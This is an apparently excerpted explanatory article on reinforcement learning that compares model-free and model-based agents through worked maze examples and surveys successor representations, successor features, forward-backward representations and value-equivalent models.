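# Value-Equivalent Models, Partial Models and Successor Representations: Between Model-Free and Model-Based Agents

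## What model-free and model-based agents learn

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from reward. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot or, in psychology, a rat in a maze. Each time it acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Textbooks sort these agents by whether they learn a model of their environment. A model-free agent learns how much reward to expect from each action, while a model-based agent learns what each action leads to and works out the expected reward from that.

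Several well-studied agents fit neither description. Some use successor representations, which store the long-run consequences of a way of behaving. Others learn value-equivalent models, which are accurate only where it affects reward, such as the one in DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Still others learn partial models, which predict only selected features of what comes next. Researchers disagree about whether such agents have a model of the world at all. A numerical example of the two extremes, model-free and model-based, makes this disagreement easier to follow.

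### A maze with five states

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s,a) of then moving to each next state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

As an example, consider a maze with a hall, a west room, an east room, a red box and a blue box. In the hall, the agent chooses "west" or "east". Choosing "west" leads to the west room with probability 0.8 and to the east room with probability 0.2, while choosing "east" always leads to the east room. The west room leads only to the red box, and the east room leads only to the blue box. Opening the red box gives a reward of 10, and opening the blue box gives 5. Opening either box ends the episode, and no other action gives a reward.

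A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state, such as "always choose west in the hall" or "toss a coin in the hall". Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually by discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may care more about early rewards, the task may have a 1 − γ chance of ending or changing at each step, or γ may be a device that makes learning less noisy. The third interpretation would explain why researchers usually score trained agents without discounting. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the effect of γ with a line of three states and a reward of 1 beyond the lower end. At γ = 0, only the last step before the reward has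 any value. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle state has no reason to prefer down to up, because it can always turn round and collect the same reward later. Setting γ to 0.9 favours the short route, and the maze here uses the same value.

The value function gives the expected discounted future reward from each state under a policy. A Q-value does the same for a state and a first action, with the policy taking over afterwards. One computes both by working backwards. The red box is worth 10 and the blue box 5. The west room is one step from the red box, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the east room is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In the hall, choosing west has the Q-value

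0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5) = 7.29,

and choosing east has 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The best policy goes west, and under it the hall is worth 7.29. Under the coin-tossing policy the same hall is worth only 5.67, the average of the two Q-values. Values always belong to a policy.

Each step of that calculation is a Bellman update, which replaces a state's value with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When the goal is to find the best policy, the update uses the largest such result over the available actions. Here the answer is exact after three sweeps through the states, since no episode lasts longer than three actions. In an environment with loops, the updates only approach the answer. According to Murphy, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps cut it to a tenth.

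### Two agents in the same maze

The calculation above used the transition probabilities. An agent new to the maze does not have them, and model-free and model-based agents make up for this in different ways.

Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps a table with one Q-value for each state and action, six numbers in this maze. After every step, when the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s', it adjusts one entry:

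Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s', and η is a learning rate. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one built from a single observed transition. No term in the formula contains P. The unreliable door affects the table only through how often the agent lands in each room, and over many trips those landings average out to the right expectation. Provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the table converges to the Q-values of the best policy.

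Rewards affect earlier entries in such a table slowly. If all entries start at zero, η is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly goes through the west room to the red box, the first trip changes only the entry for opening the red box, which rises to 5. The second trip raises the west room's entry to 2.25, and the third raises the hall's entry for "west" to about 1. Once the table is good, though, choosing an action takes almost no computation. In the hall, the agent compares 7.29 with 4.05 and goes west.

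A model-based agent keeps estimates of P and r. If it has chosen west a hundred times and landed in the west room on eighty of them, it estimates the probability as 0.8. To act, it runs the backward calculation on those estimates. Computing values or actions by applying a model to possible actions is called planning. A full table of transition probabilities is larger than a table of Q-values. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 Q-values but 40,000 transition probabilities, though most of these are usually zero. The computation needed to choose an action is a bigger problem than the storage. An agent that looks ahead through every sequence of 4 actions to a depth of 10 steps must consider more than a million sequences, so in practice planners search only a few promising paths, or stop early and use stored values for the rest.

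Jensen measures this trade-off on a small grid where the agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal. The model-based agent, which searched for a path at every decision, needed fewer episodes than the Q-learner to find a good policy, but took much longer to run each one. Both results are expected given the agents' designs, though how much experience a model saves will depend on how hard the transitions are to learn, and on a small grid they are easy.

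### When the maze changes

The two agents differ most after something in the maze has changed. Two changes are enough to show it. In one, the red box is empty and everything else stays the same. In the other, the rewards stay put but the passages swap, so that the west room now leads to the blue box and the east room to the red one. The correct Q-values in the hall are then:

| | West | East | Best choice |
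|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 7.29 | 4.05 | West |
| Red box empty | 0.81 | 4.05 | East |
| Passages swapped | 4.86 | 8.10 | East |

Suppose an experimenter carries each agent straight to the red box and lets it find the box empty. The model-based agent changes one entry in r. The next time it is in the hall, it recomputes, gets 0.81 for west, and goes east, although it has never walked from the hall to an empty box. The Q-learner changes only its entry for opening the red box, leaving its entries for the hall and the west room as they were, so it still goes west from the hall. With η at 0.5, it takes four more trips through the west room before the entry for "west" drops below 4.05.

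The swapped passages are harder for the Q-learner. Its entry for the west room falls towards 4.5 as it walks the new route. The bad door occasionally sends it into the east room, and from those trips it learns that the east room is worth 9. Yet its entry for choosing "east" in the hall stays at 4.05, because a Q-learner revises an entry only when it takes that action. The entry for "west" never falls below 4.05, since both rooms are always worth at least 4.5. An agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value will therefore go west forever, even though its table contains a high value for the east room. Only the transition model connects that value to the choice of "east" in the hall, because it records that "east" leads to the east room. The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. Once the model-based agent has seen each new passage, it recomputes and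 goes east.

That last step slightly overstates how quickly the model-based agent adapts. If the agent estimates P by averaging over everything it has seen, a long history with the old passages will outweigh the first few trips through the new ones. A model that keeps only the latest outcome adapts at once but handles the unreliable door badly.

Jensen tested a version of the reward change on the cliff grid by moving the goal after 40 episodes. The model-based agent adapted quickly, but an agent that learned state values by trial and error did not. However, Jensen gave the new rewards directly to the model-based agent, so the comparison shows the benefit of recomputing once the change is known, but not how long an agent would take to discover it.

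Even some of these older designs mix model-free and model-based methods. The trial-and-error agent in that test stored values for states, which alone do not tell an agent which action to take, so Jensen gave it a one-step model to look up where each action led. It learned faster than the Q-learner because whatever it learned about a state applied to every action leading there. In the maze, such an agent would not get stuck going west. Dyna, a design from the early 1990s, has a transition model, or just a memory of past transitions. Between real actions, it applies the Q-learning update to imagined or remembered steps. It does all its planning this way, before it has to act, and then looks up a Q-value like any model-free agent.

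### What counts as a world model

In reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a one-step predictor that takes a state and an action and gives the probabilities of the next state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of these probabilities, P(s'|s,a), whose error stays within some bound, and does not include rewards in the definition.

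In a Markov environment, a one-step model is enough to simulate any policy. For example, the probability that the coin-tossing agent ends at the red box is the probability that it chooses west times the probability that the door works, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For another policy, only the action probabilities change, and P stays the same. Longer paths need more factors of the same kind. If the model is approximate, its errors build up with each step, so a model that is good for one step may be poor for fifty.

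People who study trained neural networks often use "world model" more loosely, for any internal encoding of the present state of the environment. If a network learns to play a board game from lists of moves, and a researcher can read the board position from its internal activity, that encoding is a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues do not use the term this way. An encoding of the present state need not include what each action leads to. For example, a Q-learner that steers through the maze by camera may well learn to encode which room it is in, since it needs different Q-values in different rooms. A researcher could read "hall" from its network's activity and still not know what happens when the agent chooses west.

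### Stored, derivable, computed

Arguments about these agents often conflate three questions: what the agent stores, what someone could derive from what it stores, and what it computes when it acts.

The Q-learner in the original maze shows how far apart the answers can be. It stores six Q-values, and none of them is a transition probability. But take an outsider who has the table and also knows the discount, knows that the hall itself gives no reward, and knows that "west" leads to one of the two rooms. If p is the unknown probability of reaching the west room, then

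7.29 = 0.9 × (9p + 4.5(1 − p)),

and p comes out at 0.8. The door's reliability was in the table all along. The agent itself never solves this equation; it compares 7.29 with 4.05 and goes west.

The rewards also affect what one can derive from the Q-values. If both boxes hold a reward of 5, the two rooms are worth 4.5 each. The Q-value for "west" is then 4.05 whatever p is, so the table contains no information about the door. Not knowing p doesn't affect the choices of an agent whose only rewards are in those two boxes, but it would matter if the agent were asked to reach the red box in particular.

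An agent can also store a model without computing with it when choosing an action. A Dyna agent, for example, may have a good transition model but not use it at that moment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent uses that model to plan.

The main views about the agents in between differ largely in which of the three questions they treat as decisive. Jensen places the successor representation between model-free and model-based methods, and on one view an agent that uses it is a third kind of agent because of what it stores. Researchers who work on value equivalence judge a model by its use in planning, so they consider an error harmless if it leaves the plan's values unchanged. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned a full transition model, whether or not anyone built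 one into it. On a stricter view, a "world model" must predict states, and the agent must use it to choose actions.

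## Successor representations: storing where a policy leads

The Q-learner in the maze reacted slowly to the empty red box because each of its entries combines where an action leads with the reward there. A transition model keeps the two separate, but the agent then has to plan before it acts. The successor representation (SR) also keeps them separate, but it stores where a policy leads in the long run, so the agent has very little left to compute when it chooses.

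Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that how similar an agent should expect two states' values to be depends on how similar the states that follow them are, and introduced the SR to generalise on that basis. Distance on a map can be a poor guide to this similarity. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, give the example of two places on either side of a barrier, which have neighbouring coordinates but may have very different values.

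### From single steps to long-run visits

Fix a policy π and average the transition probabilities over the actions it takes. The result is a matrix P^π, whose entry for states s and s' is the probability of moving from s to s' in one step. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the two-step probabilities, and (P^π)^k gives those for k steps. The SR adds all of these up, with the usual discount:

M = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + ...

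The identity matrix I counts the present step. Each entry M(s,s') is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s' by an agent that starts in s and follows π. Multiplying the whole series by γP^π gives the same series without its first term, so γP^πM = M − I. Rearranging gives (I − γP^π)M = I, and hence

M = (I − γP^π)^-1.

Values follow at once. Let r be the list of expected immediate rewards in each state. The expected reward k steps from now is (P^π)^k r, so the discounted total is

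V = r + γP^π r + γ²(P^π)² r + ... = Mr.

To find a state's value, the agent multiplies each state's reward by the expected discounted visits to it and adds up the results.

An example with six states shows what M contains. One path runs from state 1 to 3 to 5, and another from 2 to 4 to 6, where the episode ends. State 5 gives a reward of 10 and state 6 gives 1. With γ = 0.9, the first four rows of M are:

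| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

So V(1) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and V(2) = 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent that can choose its starting point should start in state 1.

Some authors start the count one step later, which turns M into (M − I)/γ. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) do this in their survey of the field, *Predictive representations*. The difference is only a matter of convention, but it often causes confusion when comparing formulas.

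### Learning M from experience

The formula for M uses P^π, so it might seem that an agent needs a transition model first. It doesn't. From M = I + γP^πM, each row of M equals one visit to the present state plus the discounted row of whatever state comes next. The agent can use the next state it actually observes in place of the average. After moving from s to s', it adjusts the row for s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + η [1_s + γM(s',·) − M(s,·)],

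where 1_s is a list of zeros with a 1 in position s. This is a temporal-difference update, the same kind of rule that Q-learning uses, except that it predicts visits instead of reward and produces an error for every state at once.

Suppose that M starts at zero, η is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly walks from 1 to 3 to 5. On the first trip, it learns only that each state counts as a visit to itself. On the second, the entry for reaching 5 from 3 rises to 0.225, and on the third, the entry for reaching 5 from 1 rises to about 0.1. If the agent already knows the reward of 10, it now estimates V(1) at about 1. The Q-learner in the maze had the same estimate for "west" after three trips, so learning M is no quicker than learning values directly while the rewards stay the same.

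Vértes and Sahani point out that this rule learns from errors in predicting states, a signal more typical of model-based methods. Although the rule has a model-free form, what it learns is harder to classify.

A table of M with one row per state is not enough for the agent to choose an action. The agent must either have a one-step model as well, as in Jensen's tests, or keep a separate row for each pair of state and first action. With separate rows, if rewards depend only on the state, Q(s,a) is the sum of M(s,a,s')r(s') over all s'. This larger table is the same size as a full transition table, so the SR saves computation at decision time but not memory.

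### Swapping rewards and swapping transitions

Suppose the rewards in the six-state example are swapped, so that state 5 gives 1 and state 6 gives 10. Once the agent has visited those two states and recorded the new rewards, it multiplies them by the M it already has and gets the correct values, V(1) = 0.81 and V(2) = 8.1, without walking either path again.

Next, an experimenter restores the rewards and swaps the transitions, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5, then places the agent in states 3 and 4 until it has relearned those two rows. The agent now has the correct values for both states, V(3) = 0.9 and V(4) = 9. But the row for state 1 still contains 0.81 expected visits to state 5, because the agent updates that row only when it leaves state 1.

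| | V(1) from stored M | True V(1) | V(2) from stored M | True V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rewards swapped | 0.81 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Transitions swapped | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

The agent still prefers state 1, although its row for state 3 now contains no visits to state 5. A model-based agent would have recomputed both values, as it did in the maze.

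In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in simulated mazes. In one test, an SR agent explored at random. The researchers then repeatedly placed it at a newly rewarded spot, without letting it walk there. Back at the start, it took the shortest path to the reward on its first attempt. In another test, they blocked the agent's usual route and let it discover the barrier only from the neighbouring square. Back at the start, it still headed for the barrier. They tried a wide range of parameter settings and report that none lets an agent pass a test that its algorithm fails.

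The SR agent passes the reward test but fails the transition test, which is the best evidence for treating it as a third kind of agent. A model-free agent fails both tests, a model-based agent passes both, and an agent that simply averaged model-free and model-based values should be partly right on each. The SR agent's pattern follows directly from what it stores, and gives psychologists something to look for in people and animals.

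Carvalho and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the questions an agent can answer. An agent with a transition model can compute the answer to almost any question about the future, given enough time. An agent with what they call a predictive representation has stored the answers to certain questions and can look them up quickly. They count both the SR and a table of Q-values as predictive representations. The two differ in which answers they store.

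Russek and colleagues are unsure that "model-free" is the right word for an agent that learns M by temporal differences, since M is "a sort of long-run transition model". Their doubt has some basis. If every step carries a chance 1 − γ of stopping, multiplying a row of M by 1 − γ gives the probabilities of where the agent stops. From state 1, these are 0.1 for state 1, 0.09 for state 3 and 0.081 for state 5. The remaining 0.729 is the probability that the episode ends first. Carvalho and colleagues call such a distribution a successor model and describe it as a different kind of environment model. The agent can use it to judge whether it is likely to reach a state within some horizon, but not when. An entry of 0.81 in M could mean a certain visit in two steps or a visit in one step with probability 0.9. Inverting the whole matrix would show which, but the agent never does this to compute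 a value.

Storing more than M could fix the failure on changed transitions. Russek and colleagues propose one agent that learns one-step transitions and recomputes M from them before each decision, and another that updates its predictions by replaying past experience between decisions. Both approaches help, but the first agent has a transition model by any definition, so its success is weak evidence of what M can do alone.

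### A new reward and an old policy

The stored M has a second weakness, even when only rewards change. Mr correctly gives the value of the policy the agent was following when it learned M, but a different policy may be better under the new rewards. The six-state example doesn't show this problem because the agent has no choices to make after it starts.

Jensen illustrates the problem using a small environment in which the agent goes left or right and then up or down. The agent first learns with a small reward in the upper left corner and a larger one in the upper right, so it goes right. Jensen then adds a large reward on the left. If the new reward is in the upper left corner, the agent recomputes its values and correctly goes left. If it is in the lower left corner, the agent still goes right, because it rarely went down after going left under the old policy and M therefore contains very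 few visits to that corner. If it went down one time in twenty, for example, a reward of 100 there would add at most 5 to the value of going left.

A model-based agent does not have this problem, because it can compute the value of going left and then choosing the best action, while the SR agent can only compute the value of going left and then following its old policy. The SR agent can use the new values to improve its policy, learn a new M for the improved policy, and repeat, but this takes more experience. Carvalho and colleagues regard the first set of recomputed values as "a good first guess", which seems fair for small changes in reward, but in Jensen's example these values send the agent the wrong way.

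### Successor features and a library of policies

The SR also becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, count features instead. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers describing state s, such as whether there is milk or a fork there. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of those numbers:

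ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ(s_0) + γφ(s_1) + γ²φ(s_2) + ...],

starting in state s with action a and following π afterwards. The agent learns ψ by the same temporal-difference rule, with φ(s) in place of 1_s. If φ has one entry per state, with a 1 for the present state and zeros elsewhere, ψ is the SR again.

To turn feature counts into values, the agent needs the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w. The weights w describe the task. Then every reward along the way is a weighted sum with the same weights, and the total is

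Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w.

For a new task, the agent uses new weights w. If the features are apple, milk, fork and knife, the task "get milk" has the weights (0, 1, 0, 0).

The linear-reward condition limits which rewards the agent can represent. The weights cannot express a reward for a feature that φ leaves out. They also cannot express "milk is worth 1, but only if there is no apple" unless φ has another entry for that combination. With one feature per state, any reward that depends only on the state is linear, but the agent must then store the full table again. Carvalho and colleagues note that researchers have mostly designed the features by hand. An agent can also learn them, for example by adjusting φ and w together to reduce the squared difference between φ(s)·w and the rewards it observes, but features learned from a few tasks may not suit the next one.

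Successor features alone still describe an old policy. Barreto and colleagues' other proposal, generalised policy improvement, partly addresses this by keeping several policies, each with its own successor features. Given new weights w, the agent computes ψ_i(s,a)·w for every stored policy i and every action a, takes the action with the highest result across all policies, and repeats the process in the next state.

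In Jensen's example, a second stored policy that turns down after going left would be enough for the agent to adapt. The successor features of "go left, then follow the second policy" include the lower left corner, so the new reward raises the value of going left. This works even if the second policy would itself have gone right at the start, since ψ(s,a) covers every first action. If no stored policy ever turns down there, the agent still can't tell that going left can lead to the reward.

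Carvalho and colleagues state the guarantee for tasks whose weights are a linear combination of the training tasks' weights. From every state and first action, the combined policy does at least as well as each stored policy. It may do better by following different stored policies in different states, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal. The agent evaluates one new step followed by old behaviour, and doesn't search over longer sequences of new steps.

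### When successor features amount to a model

Depending on the features, successor features can be exactly Q-values split into two factors, as they have appeared so far, or they can amount to a model. Lehnert and Littman (2019) prove both results in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

In the first setting, the features are fixed in advance and the reward is linear in them. Lehnert and Littman compare an agent that learns successor features with one that learns Q-values as a weighted sum of the same features. If both start from matching estimates, learn from the same experience and use the same rule for choosing later actions in their targets, they have identical Q-values after every update. The three trips through the six-state example were a simple case of this. Splitting the Q-values into successor features and reward weights helps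 only when the weights change.

In the second setting, the agent learns the features too, and they have to meet a stronger condition. Write φ(s) for the latent state, a vector that stands in for the full state. The condition has two parts. The expected immediate reward for each action must be a linear function of φ(s), and so must the successor features for each action. In symbols, there is a list of weights w_a and a matrix F_a for every action a such that

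E[r | s,a] = φ(s)·w_a and ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s)F_a,

reading φ(s) as a row. Lehnert and Littman call this a linear successor feature model. Earlier versions of successor features did not require φ(s) to predict its own long-run totals in this way.

To see why that makes it a model, suppose first that φ sorts states into groups, with one entry per group. The condition then requires any two states in a group to have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group, for every action. If they differed, their successor features would differ, and no single row of F_a could fit both. If the condition holds for one policy defined on the groups, it holds for all such policies. The dependence on the old policy disappears because the matrices for all the actions together determine the one-step transitions between groups.

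Lehnert and Littman call such a representation reward-predictive, meaning that one can use φ(s) to compute the expected reward at each step of any action sequence. A value-predictive representation only has to support the Q-values of one policy. In their example, two states have the same Q-values under random actions but different best actions. A value-predictive representation can merge these states, and if it does, an agent that uses it can never learn to treat them differently.

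The results extend to latent vectors with arbitrary real entries and to conditions that hold only approximately. The error in the predicted reward grows at most linearly with the number of steps if the latent transition matrices do not stretch vectors, but it may grow exponentially if they do. This is a known weakness of one-step models, and it is expected here because the method is equivalent to learning one.

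With real-valued vectors, predicting rewards no longer requires predicting states. In one of Lehnert and Littman's examples, state A always leads to a place that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. State B leads with equal probability to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives none. The expected rewards from A and B are the same, so a reward-predictive representation may merge them. The merged representation does not record the even chance of getting no reward from B. This does not matter for an agent that maximises expected reward, but an agent that relies on this representation could not estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

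They also tested whether, unlike the SR, a learned representation could be reused in a changed environment. In one experiment, an agent learned a 50-dimensional representation on a 100-square grid, then kept it fixed on another grid with different walls and goals. With the reward-predictive representation, the agent often found a near-optimal route from less data than a model-based agent with no representation to reuse, but with a value-predictive one it almost always failed.

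A second experiment shows the limits of reusing a representation, using a lock with three dials of five positions each, one of which is broken and spins at random. A reward-predictive representation of this lock leaves out the broken dial, which reduces 125 states to 25. When the experimenters changed the winning combination and reversed the direction of another dial, Q-learning with the old representation was nearly as fast as with a hand-made one. When they broke a different dial instead, the old representation left out a dial that now mattered, and the agent did worse than with no representation at all. The old representation can therefore still help after transitions and rewards change, as long as the same states remain interchangeable. These are small simulated environments, and in the grid and lock tests the training data or tables covered every state and action. Lehnert and Littman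 leave to future work how well an agent would learn such a representation from patchy experience.

Their results show that "successor features" can mean either a way of storing one policy's values or a way of learning a compressed model, depending on what one requires of φ. They therefore don't support calling every agent with successor features model-based.

### Forward-backward representations

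Generalised policy improvement needs a good library of policies, and successor features need suitable features. In 2021, Touati and Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations as an attempt to learn both at once, before the agent has any reward.

They start from the successor measure, which extends the SR to environments with infinitely many states. In a continuous space, the expected number of visits to any single point is usually zero, so the successor measure gives the expected discounted time spent in each region. The calculation below uses discrete states, for which the successor measure and the SR are the same.

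The agent learns a whole family of policies π_z, one for each vector z of some fixed length d. It also trains two neural networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and z, while the backward network B takes only a possible future state. Each gives a vector of length d, and together they approximate the successor measure:

M^{π_z}(s,a,s') ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s') ρ(s'),

where ρ(s') is how common s' is in the training data. Multiplying by a reward and summing over future states gives

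Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s')B(s') over the data.

The last step is to define π_z as the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. When z = z_r, the policy's Q-values for the reward r are F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, so it is greedy for its own Q-values. Such a policy can't be improved, so it is optimal for r if the approximation is exact. The agent only has to compute one average over its data before it acts. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) emphasises that this requires no further interaction with the environment. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

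Training uses the same recursion as the SR. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) writes the loss for an observed step from s to s' under action a, with another state x drawn at random from the data, as

(F(s,a,z)·B(x) − γF'(s',π_z(s'),z)·B'(x))² − 2F(s,a,z)·B(s').

F' and B' are copies of the networks, held fixed during the update. The loss does not use rewards. Its squared term pulls the predicted visits to x from s towards the discounted visits to x from s', and its last term raises the prediction for the state the agent reached.

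One advantage of this approach over successor features is convenience. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods that track states directly do not need a separate objective for learning features. It also notes that tying each policy to a reward through z avoids a computationally intensive search over policies when a new task arrives. In principle, this also deals with the difficulty in Jensen's example, because the agent has learned in advance where each policy in the family leads and so doesn't evaluate the new reward under an old policy.

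The linear-reward condition still applies here, though less obviously. If d is 50, the reward affects the agent's behaviour only through the 50 averages in z_r. Two rewards with the same averages produce the same policy, even if they call for opposite actions. A larger d makes this less likely but means there is more to learn. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes alternatives that relax the linear-reward assumption, though they require a discrete codebook of policies.

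*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts forward-backward representations among the state-of-the-art methods for a demanding version of the problem, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded transitions from an unknown policy, with no rewards, and cannot try anything out until the task arrives. The recursion causes trouble in this setting because the loss uses the action that π_z would take in s', and the data may not include that action in that state. The network's estimate of where the action leads is then an extrapolation, which later updates use as a target. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the resulting errors as a weakness of offline training.

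Other recent work questions whether one average is enough to find the right policy. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for adding an adaptation step that searches the learned family for a better policy than the one z_r selects. This step would be unnecessary if the approximation were exact. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on forward-backward representations for agents that move from simulation to the real world, where a mismatch between training and use is hard to avoid.

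All of these methods adapt to new rewards in an environment whose transitions stay the same. F, like M, stores the long-run results of the transitions in the training data. Suppose the paths from states 3 and 4 were swapped after training, and a forward-backward agent with a separate F for every state retrained F only at those two states. The agent would still head for state 1. A neural network shares parameters between states, so retraining it at states 3 and 4 would also change F at state 1, but not necessarily correctly.

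## Value equivalence: modelling only what planning needs

Successor representations greatly reduce the planning an agent has to do by storing long-run consequences in advance. An agent with a value-equivalent model still plans, but its model has to be accurate about fewer things. A Bellman update uses the model only to compute the expected reward and the average value of the next state. Two models that give the same results for both lead to the same plan, even if one predicts states that never occur.

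Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for modelling only what planning needs. An agent can't represent everything that happens in a complex environment, so its model will contain errors. Designers usually fit the model to observed transitions before giving it to a planner. Such a model may use much of its limited capacity on irrelevant details, such as the moving background of a camera image, and misrepresent the details that determine which of two actions is better. Designers who know that the model will only be used to compute values can instead allow errors where they don't affect those values.

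### Why the most likely model can plan worse

An agent usually fits a transition model by maximum likelihood. Of all the models it can represent, it picks the one that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. With enough data, this finds the true probabilities if the agent can represent them, but problems arise if it can't.

Grimm and colleagues show this with an environment that has three states, X, Y and Z. Every arrival in X gives a reward of 1, and every action in Y or Z leads to X. In X the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it in X. Suppose the agent's model must give X and Z the same probability, so that it has only one number to learn per action, the probability of Y. Maximum likelihood sets that number to its true value and splits the remaining probability equally between X and Z. The table compares this model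 with one fitted to match the true probability of X as closely as possible. Its last two columns give the value of X with γ = 0.9 if the agent always chooses a or always chooses b.

| | Action a leads to X, Y, Z | Action b leads to X, Y, Z | Always a | Always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 7.06 | 6.10 |
| Most likely model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 5.71 | 6.10 |
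| Model fitted to values | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 6.55 | 6.10 |

An agent that plans with the most likely model wrongly chooses b, while one that plans with the third model correctly chooses a. Y and Z are worth the same, so the planner only needs the probability of X, and the third model gets as close to 0.6 as its one number allows. Its likelihood is still about as low as possible, because it gives probability 0 to the move from X to Y under action a, which happens four times in ten.

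Grimm and colleagues deliberately restricted the model to show this effect, but others have found it in ordinary neural-network models. Lambert and colleagues named it "objective mismatch" in 2020. They found, as *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) summarises it, that a model's accuracy is only loosely related to how well an agent performs with it, and that a lower model error can come with worse control. The 2026 paper also finds that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to planning in models that predict latent states. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports a similar gap in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It compared agents trained to predict the next observation with agents trained on deliberately mismatched observations, and concluded that better prediction can't be the only source of the gains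 in task performance. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers who score video-generating models by image quality are repeating the mistake of judging models by their accuracy.

These results concern imperfect models, where a model with a lower average error may still have a larger error where it matters for planning. They do not show that accuracy is bad for planning, since a perfect model would support perfect plans.

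### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed a remedy before Grimm and colleagues gave the idea its general form. Their value-aware model learning, which they presented in full in 2017, replaces likelihood with an error measured in values. For a state s, an action a and a function V that assigns a number to every state, the error of a learned model P̂ is

[Σ P̂(s'|s,a) V(s') − Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]²,

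where both sums run over the next states s'. The agent doesn't know P, but it can estimate the second sum by averaging V over the next states it observes. The error is zero whenever the two averages agree, however different the probabilities are.

The difficulty is choosing V. Ideally, it would be the value function that planning will eventually produce, but the agent needs a model to produce it. The 2017 method minimises the model's worst-case error over a set of candidate functions. This protects the agent whichever candidate turns out to be right, but it may require accuracy for functions that planning never uses. In 2018, Farahmand proposed an iterative version that fits the model using the agent's current value estimate, uses the model to improve that estimate, and repeats. This spends less effort on irrelevant functions, but the agent must refit the model as its value estimate changes.

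Others have applied the same idea to agents that adjust a policy directly instead of computing values. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes one such method, which gives more weight to model errors in the states and actions where they would most affect the next policy update.

### When two models are value equivalent

Grimm and colleagues asked which models are good enough for a given use. For them a model consists of predicted rewards r and transition probabilities P. Together with a policy π, it determines a Bellman update, which turns any function v of the states into a new one:

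T_π v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The function v doesn't have to be the value function of any policy. It may be a rough early estimate, or any other list of numbers with one entry per state.

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if, for every policy π in Π and every function v in V, they give the same T_π v in every state. A model described simply as value-equivalent is one that matches the environment in this sense.

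Suppose an action leads to state s1 or s2, each with probability 0.5, and V contains one function, which assigns 0 to s1, 10 to s2 and 5 to a third state, s3. A model predicts that the action always leads to s3. The average value of the true next state is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the value of s3. If the model also predicts the reward correctly, its Bellman update equals the true one, even though the model never predicts the state the agent reaches.

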